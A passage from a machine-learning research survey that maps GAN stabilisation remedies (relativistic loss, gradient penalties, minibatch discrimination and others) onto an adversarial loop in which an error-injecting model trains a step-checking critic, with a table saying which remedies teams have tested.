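| Relativistic | *R*₁ and *R*₂ | 1,000 |

The penalties made training stable, and the paired comparison kept the output varied by tying the generator to every real sample. Neither result carries over easily to an injector-critic loop. There the real samples are correct steps, so the same loss might keep the injector working on many kinds of problem, but it wouldn't make the injector use many kinds of error.

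The second row also shows that a convergence proof may not predict what happens in training. Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic loss with *R*₁ alone converges if training starts close enough to the equilibrium. But training diverged at every penalty strength they tried from 0.1 to 100, probably because it starts far from the equilibrium. A similar proof for an injector and critic would not show that they converge from a distant starting point either.

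Others have since adopted the recipe. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the same loss and penalties in its GAN baseline, though choosing a penalty schedule still required trying several.

### Which remedies teams have tested

In the table, a remedy counts as tested only if a team ran a loop with and without it. Related loops include adversarial distillation, RARO and systems that write their own training problems.

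| GAN remedy | Counterpart for an injector and critic | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| More updates for the weaker network | Train the weaker model alone, or match it with an older opponent | Yes, in SPC, though a restart clouds the result |
| Optimistic updates | The same updates for both models | Yes, by Juneja and colleagues, without repeated runs |
| Random changes to real and generated samples alike | Harmless rewrites of correct work | Yes, in BugLab, with mixed results |
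| Old samples in the discriminator's batches | A pool of earlier injectors' errors | Only in related loops, by Ma and colleagues and Cai and colleagues |
| Relativistic loss | A critic that compares an edited step with the original | Only in related loops, by Chi and colleagues and Cai and colleagues |
| Pretraining before the contest | Fine-tuning on labelled steps | Only in a related loop, by Chi and colleagues |
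| Minibatch discrimination | A penalty for repeating error types | Only in a related loop, by Li and colleagues, who penalised repeats of earlier questions |
| Packing | A separate model that compares groups of injected and natural errors | Untested |
| Unrolled updates | A reward measured against a copy of the critic that has practised on the injector's edits | Untested |
| A generator loss that still works when the discriminator is confident | A finer score than the critic's verdict | Untested on its own, though *Hide and Seek with LLMs* uses one |
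| Gradient penalties | A KL penalty on the critic | Untested; Juneja and colleagues kept theirs in every variant |
| Spectral normalisation | None that suits a critic | Untested |
| Early stopping before collapse | Keeping the checkpoint with the best recall on natural errors and correct work | Untested |
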